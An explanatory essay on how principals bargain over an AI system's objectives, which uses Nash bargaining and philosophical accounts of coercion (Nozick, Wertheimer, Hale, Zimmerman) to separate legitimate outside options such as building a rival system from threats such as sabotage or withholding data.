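# Threats and legitimate outside options in bargaining over AI objectives

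## What is bargained over, and why the fallback matters

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the objectives people want them to. Much of the technical work considers the simple case where one person, or a group that mostly agrees, decides what the system is for. But the people with a say in a system often want different things from it. If none of them can impose an alignment target, meaning the objective, values or rules the system will follow, they have to bargain over it.

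A party's share of a bargain depends partly on what it would have if the talks failed. A company can hold out for better terms if it could build its own AI system, or if it could wreck its partner's business. Most people would call the first an ordinary alternative and the second a threat, though many real cases fall in between. In standard bargaining models, both can improve a company's terms equally.

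### One system, several principals

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. He also gives the everyday example of a couple buying a household robot. In both cases the owners will sometimes want conflicting things, and someone has to decide in advance how the system will handle those conflicts. If the parties cannot agree, they may each prefer to get a separate system. The couple would then have two robots working against each other in one house, and the nations could end up in an arms race that leaves each side less time to check that its system is safe. Critch argues that the question of whose values a shared system should serve only comes up if sharing is attractive enough for that system to exist.

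*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls the people, companies and states on whose behalf an AI system acts its principals. The principals negotiate over the system's policy, a rule that gives its action for every history of observations and actions. The simplest approach would be to have the system maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities (numbers that measure how much each of them values an outcome) and to bargain over the weights.

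Giving each principal's interests a fixed weight works if the principals share the same beliefs about the world, but principals with different beliefs can do better. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A robot that weighs their interests equally cuts the cake in half, for 20 each. Both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed pair of weights produces that policy. Critch and Russell show that the best policies keep shifting weight toward the principal whose beliefs better predict what the system observes.

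Pareto optimality still leaves the starting weights open. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, and a great many policies meet that condition. As Critch points out, one of them serves the first principal and ignores the second, which no two nations would be likely to agree on. The second nation's ability to walk away rules it out. Each party has a BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and has no reason to accept a policy that leaves it worse off than that.

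Critch gave an everyday example in a podcast interview with Filan. If they had not agreed on terms for the interview, Critch would have spent the day writing, so the interview had to be worth more to Critch than a day of writing. For the same reason, a clumsily drafted plan may leave one side just below its BATNA, and that side then drops out, when a better draft could have kept it in without making anyone worse off.

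In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd (2024) applies bargaining to whole societies rather than pairs of owners. Lloyd is concerned that an AI system's target might reflect the values of only one part of society. Writers on AI ethics had already suggested two kinds of remedy. One is to follow the verdicts of a "moral parliament", real or simulated, whose members represent the moral views that people hold. The other is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness", which roughly means scoring each option under each moral view and averaging the scores according to the weight each view carries. Lloyd objects that both can pass over an attractive compromise. Under simple majority voting, for example, a compromise loses if 60% of voters slightly prefer another option, even if the other 40% find that option intolerable. Lloyd instead proposes a target based on bargaining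 theory.

A nation can leave Critch's negotiation and build its own machine, but a citizen or a moral view usually has no such alternative. If a designer computes a bargain on behalf of a whole society, someone has to specify what each party would get without an agreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which connects game theory with the training of AI agents, notes that designers need this fallback but usually leave it implicit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise without actual bargaining, has the same gap, since it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. The fallback is therefore sometimes a fact about the world and sometimes a designer's choice, and a designer who chooses it also decides whether a party's power to hurt others will count in its favour.

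### Fallbacks, threats and offers

In bargaining theory, the fallback is usually called the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union and the tariff it will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Kıbrıs stresses that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

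An outside option is something a party can do for itself by leaving the negotiation. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models negotiate, defines a party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) as the value of its best outside option. An outside option helps determine the disagreement point, which is what a party ends up with if talks fail, but the two can differ because the disagreement point also depends on what the other side does next. A firm with a good plan for operating alone may still fare badly if its former partner tries to ruin that plan.

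Threats and offers are both proposals to do one thing if the recipient agrees and another if the recipient refuses. Telling them apart requires a baseline against which to compare the outcome of refusal. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave them no worse off. "Give my values more weight or I will corrupt your training data" is a threat on almost any reading, while "Give my values more weight and I will lend you my engineers" is normally an offer. The classification can depend on how the baseline is set, and philosophers disagree about that. Some set it by what the recipient has a right to, and others by facts such as what would normally happen.

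### The Nash split

Once the parties know their fallbacks, they still need a way to choose an agreement. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) observe in *Intuitions of Compromise* that a common way to pick a compromise is to add up everyone's utility and take the option with the largest sum. This doesn't help when the parties are dividing something they value equally. If two principals share 100 hours of a system's working time, and each hour is worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it, every division has a total utility of 100.

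The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer that does use the fallbacks. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. The solution is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(A's payoff − A's fallback) × (B's payoff − B's fallback)

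Nash derived this product from four conditions that any reasonable solution should meet, and showed that only this rule meets them all. The agreement should be Pareto optimal. If the two parties' positions are symmetric, they should get the same. The scale used to measure utility should make no difference. And if the parties would choose an agreement from a list of possibilities, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The last condition is the most controversial, as Kıbrıs notes, and has led other theorists to propose different rules.

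In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap possessions, and their fallback is to keep what they already own. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

When the parties can pass value back and forth freely, as with money or the hours of working time, the rule becomes very simple: both make the same profit over their fallbacks. To find A's share, take the total, subtract both fallbacks, and give A half of what remains on top of A's own fallback. This rearranges to:

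A's share = (total + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

B gets the rest. The formula assumes that the total is larger than the two fallbacks combined, since otherwise there is nothing to gain by agreeing. It also assumes that the parties can transfer value one for one, which will often be false when moral or political commitments are involved. More computing time cannot always compensate a principal who cares about free speech for a loss of free speech. In such cases the arithmetic changes, but Nash's rule still measures each party's gain from its fallback.

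Because A's fallback appears in the formula, A has a reason to overstate it. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate her alternative so that Bob will concede more weight to her values. Under the formula, Alice gains half a unit for each extra unit that Bob believes. If both exaggerate and each claims a fallback of 55 out of a total of 100, they will conclude that no deal is possible when one is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that an AI system could mediate by hearing from each party in private, under rules that give nobody cause to regret having shared information. That might help with false claims about fallbacks, but it would not address accurate claims that rest on one party's real ability to harm the other.

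### The same split from a rival system and from sabotage

Suppose two principals, A and B, have 100 units to divide. At first, each would have 20 if the talks failed, and the formula gives them 50 each. A's position then changes in one of two ways. In the first, A finds that it could build a rival system worth 40 to itself, while B would still have 20. In the second, A has no rival system but could sabotage B if the talks failed. A would lose 5 and B would lose 25, and B believes A would do it.

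| A's position | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special alternative | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Can build a rival system | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Can sabotage B | 15 | −5 | 60 | 40 |

A gains the same 10 units either way, because the formula uses only the difference between the two fallbacks, which is 20 in both versions. Raising A's fallback by one unit gives A another half a unit, and so does lowering B's by one. So a threat benefits the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. A's threat advantage is the extra share it gets from its power to harm B, which here is the whole 10 units.

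The situations are otherwise very different. If the talks break down, the two principals end up with 60 units between them when A has a rival system, but 10 after sabotage. B can refuse the deal when A can build a rival and still have the 20 units it would have had anyway, whereas B loses 25 units by refusing when A can sabotage it.

The fallbacks alone don't show whether A has threatened B. B might face −5 for reasons that have nothing to do with A. Perhaps B has borrowed heavily and will fail without a deal, while A could make 15 on its own. The numbers are then the same as in the sabotage case, although nobody has threatened anyone. Kıbrıs explains that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however different they are physically. Theorists call this property welfarism, and some have criticised it.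 Every rule in the Kıbrıs survey has it, so replacing Nash's rule with another of them would still leave out how the fallbacks came about.

The exact tie at 60 depends on A and B having equal bargaining power. A weighted version of Nash's rule gives the stronger party a larger part of the gains. If A takes 60% of the gains instead of half, its share is 64 with the rival system and 69 with the sabotage threat, so the stronger party does better with the threat.

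Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This condition excludes sabotage, so Bill cannot break Jack's pen. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a part. Bargaining over powerful AI systems is unlikely to meet the 1950 condition, because what one developer or government does after talks fail can easily affect the others.

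### Three disputed ways of walking away

Building a rival AI system seems the clearest case of a legitimate outside option, since it is the fallback Critch assumes, but it can also leave the other party worse off. In Critch's example of the two nations, competition leaves each side less time to make its system safe. Suppose that A's rival system, worth 40 to A, also cuts B's fallback from 20 to 10. The formula now gives A 65. Of the 15 units A gains over an even split, 10 come from A's own better fallback and 5 from the damage to B's. It is debatable whether those 5 units are a threat advantage or an ordinary result of competition.

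Withholding data or compute (the chips and machine time needed to train and run AI systems) is harder to classify. Suppose B's fallback of 20 depends on data that A supplies, and A says it will cut off the data if the talks fail. B's fallback drops to 0 and A's share rises to 60, even though A hasn't broken or stolen anything. If the baseline includes the data, because of a contract or long practice, A has made a threat. If B had no claim to the data and no reason to expect it, B's baseline was already 0, and A is offering to keep supplying the data.

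Regulatory retaliation can arise when a government wants an AI company to change what its system will and won't do. The government may be able to cancel contracts, refuse licences or open investigations, any of which would worsen the company's fallback, perhaps with little harm to itself. It may also have good reasons to take these steps whatever the company says about its system. An official who tells the company about a step is giving a warning if the government will take it in any case, and making a threat if the government would take it only to win compliance, though the company may hear the same words either way.

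## Baselines set by rights: Nozick and Wertheimer

The modern argument over which baseline separates a threat from an offer began in 1969 with the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion". Earlier writers had mostly thought of coercion as force or the threat of force, with the state as the main example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, Nozick shifted the discussion to conditional proposals and how they change the recipient's reasons for acting. Most later accounts build on the essay or start by disagreeing with it.

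### Nozick's conditions

Nozick looked for conditions that would settle whether one person, P, has coerced another, Q, into not doing some action A. In the encyclopedia's slightly simplified version, P has coerced Q if and only if all of these hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
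4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The list also covers making someone do something. In these terms, a supplier that pressures its partner into accepting a new alignment target has kept the partner from refusing.

Some of the conditions rule out cases that simpler definitions would wrongly count as coercion. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on Nozick's essay, gives the example of someone who shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and intends to shoot if the listener takes it. The listener has seen a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the shout as advice about the rock, and stops. The speaker made the listener stop but did not coerce them. A listener who understands the threat but complies only because the speaker would otherwise be upset is not coerced either.

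Under the fifth condition, a threat that Q defies is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers accept this, but others, such as Grant Lamond, think coercion is something the coercer does, whether or not it works.

Nozick also used the speaker's reasons to separate threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that the business will close if the staff vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote. It is a warning if the employer would prefer to close once the union had won and says so only to inform people. The case is harder when the employer really would close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. Nozick compared this with a teacher who tells a lazy student to expect a fail. The teacher hopes the student will work harder but would give the failing grade anyway, so Nozick counts the statement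 as a warning. The teaching notes point out that critics may find this distinction unstable, since the speaker is still trying to change what the listener does.

A company that mentions its plan for a rival AI system during negotiations is in much the same position as the teacher. It brings the plan up to get better terms. On Nozick's view, it is giving a warning if it would build the system for its own sake after the talks failed, and making a threat if the plan makes sense only as a way to frighten the other side.

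### How one sentence can be a threat or an offer

The third condition alone does not separate a threat from an ordinary price. A travel agent also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusal, since a customer who keeps their money gets no holiday. Threats and prices both have the form "P will bring about this consequence if and only if Q does that." The encyclopedia's example is "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a drug company with a life-saving medicine.

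To tell threats from offers, the encyclopedia follows a procedure adapted from the philosophers Michael Gorr and Mitchell Berman. Every such proposal contains two conditional statements, one for compliance and one for refusal. The procedure compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. For the robber's victim, the worse outcome is to keep the wallet and get hurt. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. For the travel agent's customer, the worse outcome is to keep the money and get no holiday. This leaves the customer in the same position as before, so the agent has made an offer.

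Philosophers use the term "throffers" for proposals that combine a benefit for agreeing with a harm for refusing. Under this procedure they count as threats, because only the worse outcome matters. A developer that threatens to sabotage its partner for refusing is still making a threat if it also promises to lend the partner engineers for agreeing.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of the three adjectives can refer to what is likely to happen or to what ought to happen. A teacher may expect a pupil to arrive late, as a prediction, and also expect the pupil to arrive on time, as a demand. The two senses usually give the same baseline. For example, people aren't generally shot for keeping their wallets, and they shouldn't be. In Nozick's best-known examples, the two senses give different baselines.

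### The slave and the addict

In one example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an improvement on what normally happens, and the slave may well welcome it. But morality forbids both beating the slave and owning one at all, so compared with what morality requires, refusing leaves the slave worse off.

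The other case involves a drug dealer and an addict. In the version in Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), the dealer usually sells the addict a dose for $20, but now will sell it only if the addict also carries out some disagreeable task. (In Nozick's version, the task is to beat somebody up.) Refusing leaves the addict worse off than usual. But Zimmerman supposes that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs at all, and compared with getting no drugs, the addict loses nothing by refusing.

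Nozick thought both proposals were threats, which means that neither baseline can be right every time. When the expected and the morally required courses of events differ, he used whichever one the recipient prefers as the baseline.

| Case | What normally happens | What morality requires | The recipient prefers | Nozick's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | The owner beats the slave | The owner does not beat the slave | What morality requires | Threat |
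| Addict | The dealer sells a dose for $20 | The dealer sells no drugs | What normally happens | Threat |

Withheld data fits the same pattern as the drug case. Suppose A has supplied data to B for years without any obligation to do so, and now says it will stop unless B gives A's values more weight in their shared system. B prefers the normal course, in which it gets the data, to the moral baseline, in which A owes it nothing. Under Nozick's rule, A has therefore made a threat, and the 10 extra units that A gained in the earlier example are a threat advantage. Zimmerman takes a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, about a donor who has given money to a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman calls this a coercive threat even though the donor had no duty to give and the demand is just.

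This may be the right verdict on the donor, but the rule has awkward results in trade. The teaching notes describe a shop that has sold bread at the same price for a year and then raises it sharply. Customers would prefer the old price, which was also the normal one, so the rule treats the increase as a threat, even though the shop has only made a worse offer. The rule also penalises generosity, because a company that has shared its data freely can't start bargaining with it without making a threat, while one that never shared can ask any price. Companies that expected others to apply the rule would therefore have a reason not to share.

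### Gorr's preference baseline

Gorr questioned why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the expected course of events differs from the morally required one. If those preferences are important enough to determine which of the two is the baseline, they should also count when the two agree. Gorr therefore used the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case.

Preferences make a poor baseline because people can prefer almost anything. Workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and customers would like free electricity. If those wishes set the baseline, an employer who proposes to fire a shirker is making a coercive threat, and so is a utility that proposes to disconnect someone who won't pay.

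Gorr did add restrictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that only preferences about what the proposer might actively do count, since otherwise a shopkeeper would be threatening people just by not giving the stock away. Gorr also excluded cases where the recipient objects to an action only because it interferes with something else the recipient wants from the proposer. The encyclopedia doubts that these restrictions exclude every ordinary transaction, and Gorr accepted the strange result that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to cut down for a fee, the proposal is coercive.

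A rival AI system is similar to Smith's television. Suppose A is already building one, B strongly opposes it, and A proposes to drop it if B concedes more weight to A's values. If B's only complaint is that it would rather have A as a partner, Gorr's restriction about competing wants may mean that A's proposal is not coercive. But if B objects to the rival system itself, perhaps because it fears a race that leaves no time for safety checks, the proposal is coercive on Gorr's account, even if A has excellent independent reasons to build the system. Most outside options worth mentioning in a negotiation are things the other side would rather not see happen, so a baseline that depends entirely on the recipient's wishes would make a large share of them threats.

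### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* offers the leading alternative. It draws on how American courts and the wider common-law tradition treat contracts, criminal responsibility, plea bargains, blackmail, and consent to searches and medical procedures. Wertheimer set out two tests, and a proposal is coercive only if it meets both.

One party, P, makes a threat to another, Q, if P indicates that, if Q refuses, P will make Q worse off than Q ought to be. In most cases this means that P proposes to violate Q's rights. The threat coerces Q only if it leaves Q with no reasonable choice but to give in.

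The rights test easily handles the examples that Gorr could not. A shirking worker has no right to keep the job, and a customer who doesn't pay has no right to electricity. In *Coercion*, an entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Kiener shows the idea's appeal with two proposals from an employer. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive, and "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, although the threatened consequence is the same.

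The choice test depends on what P demands as well as what P threatens. The threat of a beating may leave someone with no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but it would not justify murder. Kiener gives the example of a person who may damage a car to save an arm but may not kill anyone to save a flower bed.

In the earlier sabotage example, B presumably has a right that A not sabotage its systems, so A has made a threat. Whether A has also coerced B depends on B's alternatives and on what A demands. If B can get a court order or protect its systems in time, it has a reasonable alternative to giving in. And if A wants the shared system to endanger outsiders, B might have to refuse however much the sabotage would harm it.

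Small threats show why the two tests need separate treatment in a bargain. Suppose A threatens minor damage that would lower B's fallback from 20 to 16 without harming A. B could reasonably accept that loss rather than give in, so A has not coerced B in Wertheimer's sense. But the threat still raises A's share under the Nash split from 50 to 52. Anyone who wanted to keep threats from influencing an alignment target would have to exclude those 2 units using the rights test alone. The choice test is more useful for deciding whether B should be able to escape an agreement it has already signed.

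Applying the rights test also requires a view about what people owe one another when they have made no agreement. Throwing someone off a boat plainly violates their rights, but it is less clear that refusing to pull a stranger out of the water does, as discussed in the encyclopedia's notes. If the stranger has no right to be rescued, a passer-by who demands an enormous fee for an easy, safe rescue is not making a threat. The same question would arise if a company had safety research that could prevent a disaster in a competitor's AI system and demanded payment for sharing it.

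### Different questions, different baselines

Wertheimer did not think one baseline was right for every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a set of teaching notes on his book, lists three possible tests for setting a baseline. A statistical test sets it at what would be expected to happen to the recipient without the proposer's intervention. A moral test sets it at what the recipient has a right to. A phenomenological test sets it according to how the recipient experiences the proposal.

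Suppose a rescuer demands $10,000 to save a drowning swimmer. By the statistical test, this is a good offer, because the swimmer would otherwise be expected to drown. If the rescuer had a duty to help for free, it is a threat by the moral test. Wertheimer did not think we had to choose one verdict. The proposal leaves the swimmer better off than before but worse off than they should be, and people can reasonably call such offers coercive.

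He also denied that every claim about coercion needs the same facts to make it true. Pressure bad enough to invalidate a confession may not be bad enough to relieve someone of responsibility for a crime. Kiener illustrates the point with a threat to break somebody's window. The threat may be wrongful interference, but it would not excuse the victim for killing someone, and it probably would not invalidate a contract either, because the victim could refuse to sign and claim compensation for the glass.

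At least two of these questions come up in bargaining over an AI system. Predicting the agreement requires a statistical baseline, because the parties will respond to what they think would actually happen, while deciding whether the agreement deserves respect requires a moral one. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Wertheimer's analysis requires a moralized baseline for questions about wrongdoing and responsibility. In the earlier example of withheld data, we would predict that A gets 60 whether or not withholding the data is wrong. If B had a contract for the data, a regulator could say that B's fallback should have stayed at 20 and that A was entitled to only 50. If B had no contract or other claim to the data, the regulator would have no complaint about the 60.

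### The circularity objection

The regulator can do this only because the contract settles who has a right to the data. When nothing settles that, a definition of coercion based on rights seems circular.

Zimmerman pressed this objection in a debate about wages. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought that workers with no real alternative, such as those who must choose between a bad job and starvation, were being forced. Nozick replied in a later book that such workers still choose voluntarily as long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Deciding whether anyone has coerced the workers therefore requires first deciding whether the other people were entitled to their property. Zimmerman objects that once this is decided, the argument is over and nobody will care whether the workers are called coerced. Socialists and defenders of the free market had both believed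 that they were arguing about freedom and that a finding of coercion would count against capitalism, but on Nozick's definition such a finding would only repeat a conclusion about justice.

Kiener objects that this account makes the concept of coercion redundant, since calling a rights violation coercive adds nothing to the charge. He also objects that it seems to reverse the explanation. People usually think a proposal is wrong because it is coercive, but on this account it is coercive because it is wrong. Law enforcement raises another problem, since a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting lawfully, yet most people would still say the officer is coercing someone. The legal philosopher William Edmundson accepts the consequence that a just state does not coerce people when it threatens to punish crimes. Others, including Wertheimer, think a threat can be coercive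 and still be justified by other considerations.

The objection is serious for AI because many of the relevant rights are unsettled. Suppose a group of publishers bargains with a developer over how a system trained on their archives should treat the news, and the publishers say they will withdraw the archives if the talks fail. This is a threat if the developer has a right to train on the archives, but if the publishers have a right to control this use of their work, they are withholding something of their own. Each side will classify the proposal according to what it already believes about copyright, so calling it coercive will not persuade either of them.

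The problem is worse when the disputed right concerns the system's objective. Some people may think that every citizen has a right to an equal say over a very powerful system, and they would say that a group that leaves to build its own gives everyone else less than they ought to have. People who reject that right would see the group's departure as an ordinary outside option. To apply Wertheimer's test, a designer would need to know before the bargaining started how much say each group should have, which is what the bargaining was meant to determine.

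One reply is to accept the point and drop the question of coercion. Zimmerman's *More on Coercive Wage Offers* discusses a critic, the philosopher Alexander, who held that the argument over whether wage offers leave workers free has no moral significance of its own. He thought people should argue directly about whether the distribution of property is just. By the same reasoning, the publishers and the developer should stop debating who is coercing whom and argue about who ought to control the archives. That advice is honest, but accepting it means conceding that the moralized test can't resolve a dispute about rights.

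Another reply is that accounts without rights face a similar difficulty later. Zimmerman explains the slave case without appealing to rights, by pointing out that the owner keeps the slave from something better. But Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion in non-moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent. To explain that, they may need to judge whether the proposal was legitimate or whether the alternatives were bad enough. Consent matters most if the question is whether a bargain over an AI's objective should bind the people who made it.

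The objection also has less force where the parties agree on some rights and dispute others. Two developers may disagree about copyright and still accept that neither may break into the other's servers, steal its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) or assault its staff. Wertheimer's test can exclude those threats, including the sabotage case, even if the copyright dispute is unresolved. For the data and the archives, the developers would still need a contract, a court or a separate argument about ownership before they could set a baseline.

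### Hale on the power to withhold

Even settled rights may be a poor guide to legitimate bargaining power, because the law that settles them also creates much of that power. Long before Nozick, the legal theorist Robert Hale made this argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent private compulsion and leave most economic decisions alone. Hale thought the system Carver described was already full of compulsion.

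Carver believed that when the government protects property, it merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops people from touching an owner's things peacefully. The owner can lift that prohibition and can charge for doing so. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is therefore paying for legal permission to eat them.

People can easily do without peanuts, but not without food. Hale says that no law forbids eating, but the law of property forbids a person who owns nothing from eating any food without its owner's consent. Growing food requires land, and making goods to sell requires equipment, both of which also have owners. The person can therefore get money only by working for someone who has it, on terms the employer will accept. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners.

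In Hale's view, workers and customers also coerce employers. Workers can refuse to work and customers can keep their money, so an employer who pays high wages does so partly to avoid the damage of a walkout. Hale writes that "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," meaning that everyone's income depends on how much trouble they can cause by withholding something.

Hale considered several ways to separate coercion from ordinary bargaining and rejected them all. He rejected the idea that threats involve acting and promises involve helping, because a driver who demands a thousand dollars to brake before hitting a pedestrian is asking for payment to do something useful, yet everyone would call that a threat. Perhaps it is a threat because the driver has a duty to brake. But if coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion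 by definition. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, then calling pressure coercive only means that it is wrong, and can't explain why it is wrong. Hale made this circularity objection almost sixty years before Zimmerman made his version. Hale insisted that, as he used the word, calling something coercive did not condemn it.

Hale also doubted the test of motive. Some people would call it coercion to accept money for staying out of a business only if the person had planned to enter it just to extract the payment. He thought this distinction again rested on a moral judgment about whether the person deserved to be paid for giving something up. The case closely resembles that of a company that plans a rival AI system and accepts a concession for dropping it. Nozick's treatment of warnings would excuse the company if its plan was sincere.

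Hale's argument fits the Nash formula quite well, since the formula treats damaging something and withholding it the same way. Hale adds that the power to withhold often comes from the state. A developer can refuse to share its model weights partly because it stores them securely and partly because the law punishes anyone who copies them. If the law required developers to license their weights at a fixed price, their partners would have better fallbacks and more influence over a shared alignment target. A baseline based on current rights therefore builds the present distribution of legal power into the objective.

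That doesn't show that the distribution is unjust, and Hale would have agreed. He treated whether an income is justified as a separate question from whether someone obtained it by coercion. A defender of moralized baselines can reply that they were asking about justification all along. Wertheimer's test refers to what people ought to have, which may differ from what the law gives them.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski offers a different reply in *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 paper in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. He points out that the law protects people's bodies just as it protects their property. A person who refuses to donate a kidney relies on the state to stop anyone from taking it, and a patient may die because of the refusal. By Hale's reasoning, the person is coercing the patient. Zwolinski takes this to be close to a proof that something has gone wrong. If coercion is everywhere,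 people can't use the concept to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

The kidney example is a stronger objection to some of Hale's admirers than to Hale. Zwolinski mentions progressive legal scholars and conservative critics of the free market who cite Hale's argument to condemn capitalism. If coercion is enough to condemn capitalism, they have to explain why a person who refuses to give up one of two healthy kidneys shouldn't be condemned too. Hale could agree that the refusal is coercive but say it is justified, as he did with workers who withhold their labour. The complaint that the concept no longer distinguishes anything is harder to answer, because someone deciding which fallbacks should count in a bargain over an AI system learns very little from hearing that all of them are coercive.

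Zwolinski also criticizes the moralized view. If voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive, we can't use coercion to explain what is worse about a monopoly than a competitive market. He proposes to identify coercion without reference to rights and then judge how much it matters in each case. It matters less when people have other options, their vital interests are safe and power is widely spread, and more when workers have only one possible employer, as in a company town.

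On this approach, a firm's refusal to rent its chips to a developer is of little concern if a dozen other firms would rent similar chips at a similar price. If the firm is the only supplier, refusing gives it far more power over what the developer's system will be for, even though its property rights are the same. Because the concern is a matter of degree, someone must still decide how it affects each party's share. For example, if withholding the chips would raise the firm's share from 50 to 60 units, someone must decide how many of the extra 10 it should keep.

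## Baselines without rights: Zimmerman, Frankfurt and Anderson

A rights-based test can't determine whether the publishers are coercing the developer or the reverse until someone has settled who controls the archives. A test based only on facts might avoid this problem, and Zimmerman proposed one in his 1981 paper on wages. He objected that rights-based definitions are circular and also that they give the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad.

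### Coercion and lost freedom

Most people who object to coercion think it is wrong, other things being equal, because it takes away someone's freedom. This loss of freedom is hard to explain because a robbery victim who hands over their money is doing what they most want to do in the circumstances. They would rather lose the money than their life. Zimmerman answers that the victim does not want to be in those circumstances at all. They wanted to keep both their money and their life, and the robber has made that impossible. A utilitarian can object to the frustrated desire, and a Kantian can object that the robber uses the victim's preferences as a tool and ignores their ability to set their own ends.

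A definition of coercion based on rights leaves out the victim's loss of freedom. On Nozick's account, the slave owner's proposal is coercive because the owner already had a duty not to beat the slave, so the obvious explanation of why it is wrong is that the owner broke this duty. Zimmerman agrees that the owner has this duty, but thinks it can't explain what is wrong with coercion as such. He also objects that Nozick needs two explanations of why coercion is wrong. A robber's threat is coercive because carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than he would normally be. That comparison doesn't involve rights, so the threat's wrongness must come from something other than a prior duty.

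The argument will persuade only people who accept that coercion is wrong because it removes freedom. Someone who thinks that frustrating a desire matters only if the person was entitled to satisfy it will still want the definition of coercion to refer to rights.

### A better alternative that the proposer blocks

Zimmerman compares every proposal with what would happen without it, not with what ought to happen. By that standard, the slave owner makes a genuine offer when proposing to skip the beating if the slave does the task. But Zimmerman thinks some offers coerce. This one does because the slave would much rather be free than have to choose between the task and the beating, and the owner prevents the slave from being free.

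In general, P's offer to Q is coercive if four conditions hold:

1. Q prefers the situation with the proposal to the present situation.
2. Q strongly prefers some alternative situation to both of these.
3. The alternative is feasible when P makes the offer.
4. P actively prevents Q from having it.

Zimmerman's third condition counts only alternatives that are historically, technologically and economically possible, because people can always imagine something better. The same sort of wage offer can therefore be coercive in one period and not in another. Some of the first mill workers in eighteenth-century Europe had probably been better off in their villages. While village life still existed, the wage offers were coercive if the mill owners were stopping workers from returning to it. Later the villages had declined, and industry was not yet productive enough for a workable socialism. Workers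 then had no better alternative outside capitalism, so nobody could be keeping them from one.

Economic possibility raises the question of whether the proposer's costs should count against feasibility. Freeing a slave is plainly feasible, even though it costs the owner a great deal. But if costs never counted, any employer who could pay more only by going bankrupt would be withholding a feasible alternative. Zimmerman counts P's costs against feasibility if P is merely not giving Q something, but not if P is actively preventing Q from getting it.

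Suppose principal B would be much better off with an AI system of its own. If A would have to pay for it, the expense is a reason to call this alternative unfeasible. If B could pay for it but A is blocking the project, the profit A would lose by stepping aside is irrelevant to whether the alternative is feasible.

### Islands, penicillin and prosecutors

The fourth condition is the most important, and Zimmerman tests it by imagining an island with two factories. The owner of one kidnaps a worker from the mainland, where the jobs are far better, and abandons them on the island's beach. The kidnapper then offers the worker a bad job as an alternative to starving. The other owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, sees the worker's plight and makes the same offer. The worker has reason to welcome either job. Zimmerman concludes that both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper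 coerces them, because only the kidnapper prevented them from taking a mainland job.

P can coerce Q without having personally removed Q from the better situation. A slave owner who bought the slave from someone else still coerces the slave by preventing an escape. Zimmerman also imagines someone who knows that a friend can't swim and takes the life jacket out of the friend's boat before a trip. If the boat capsizes and this person then offers to rescue the friend in return for the friend's life savings, the offer is coercive, although nobody pushed the friend into the water.

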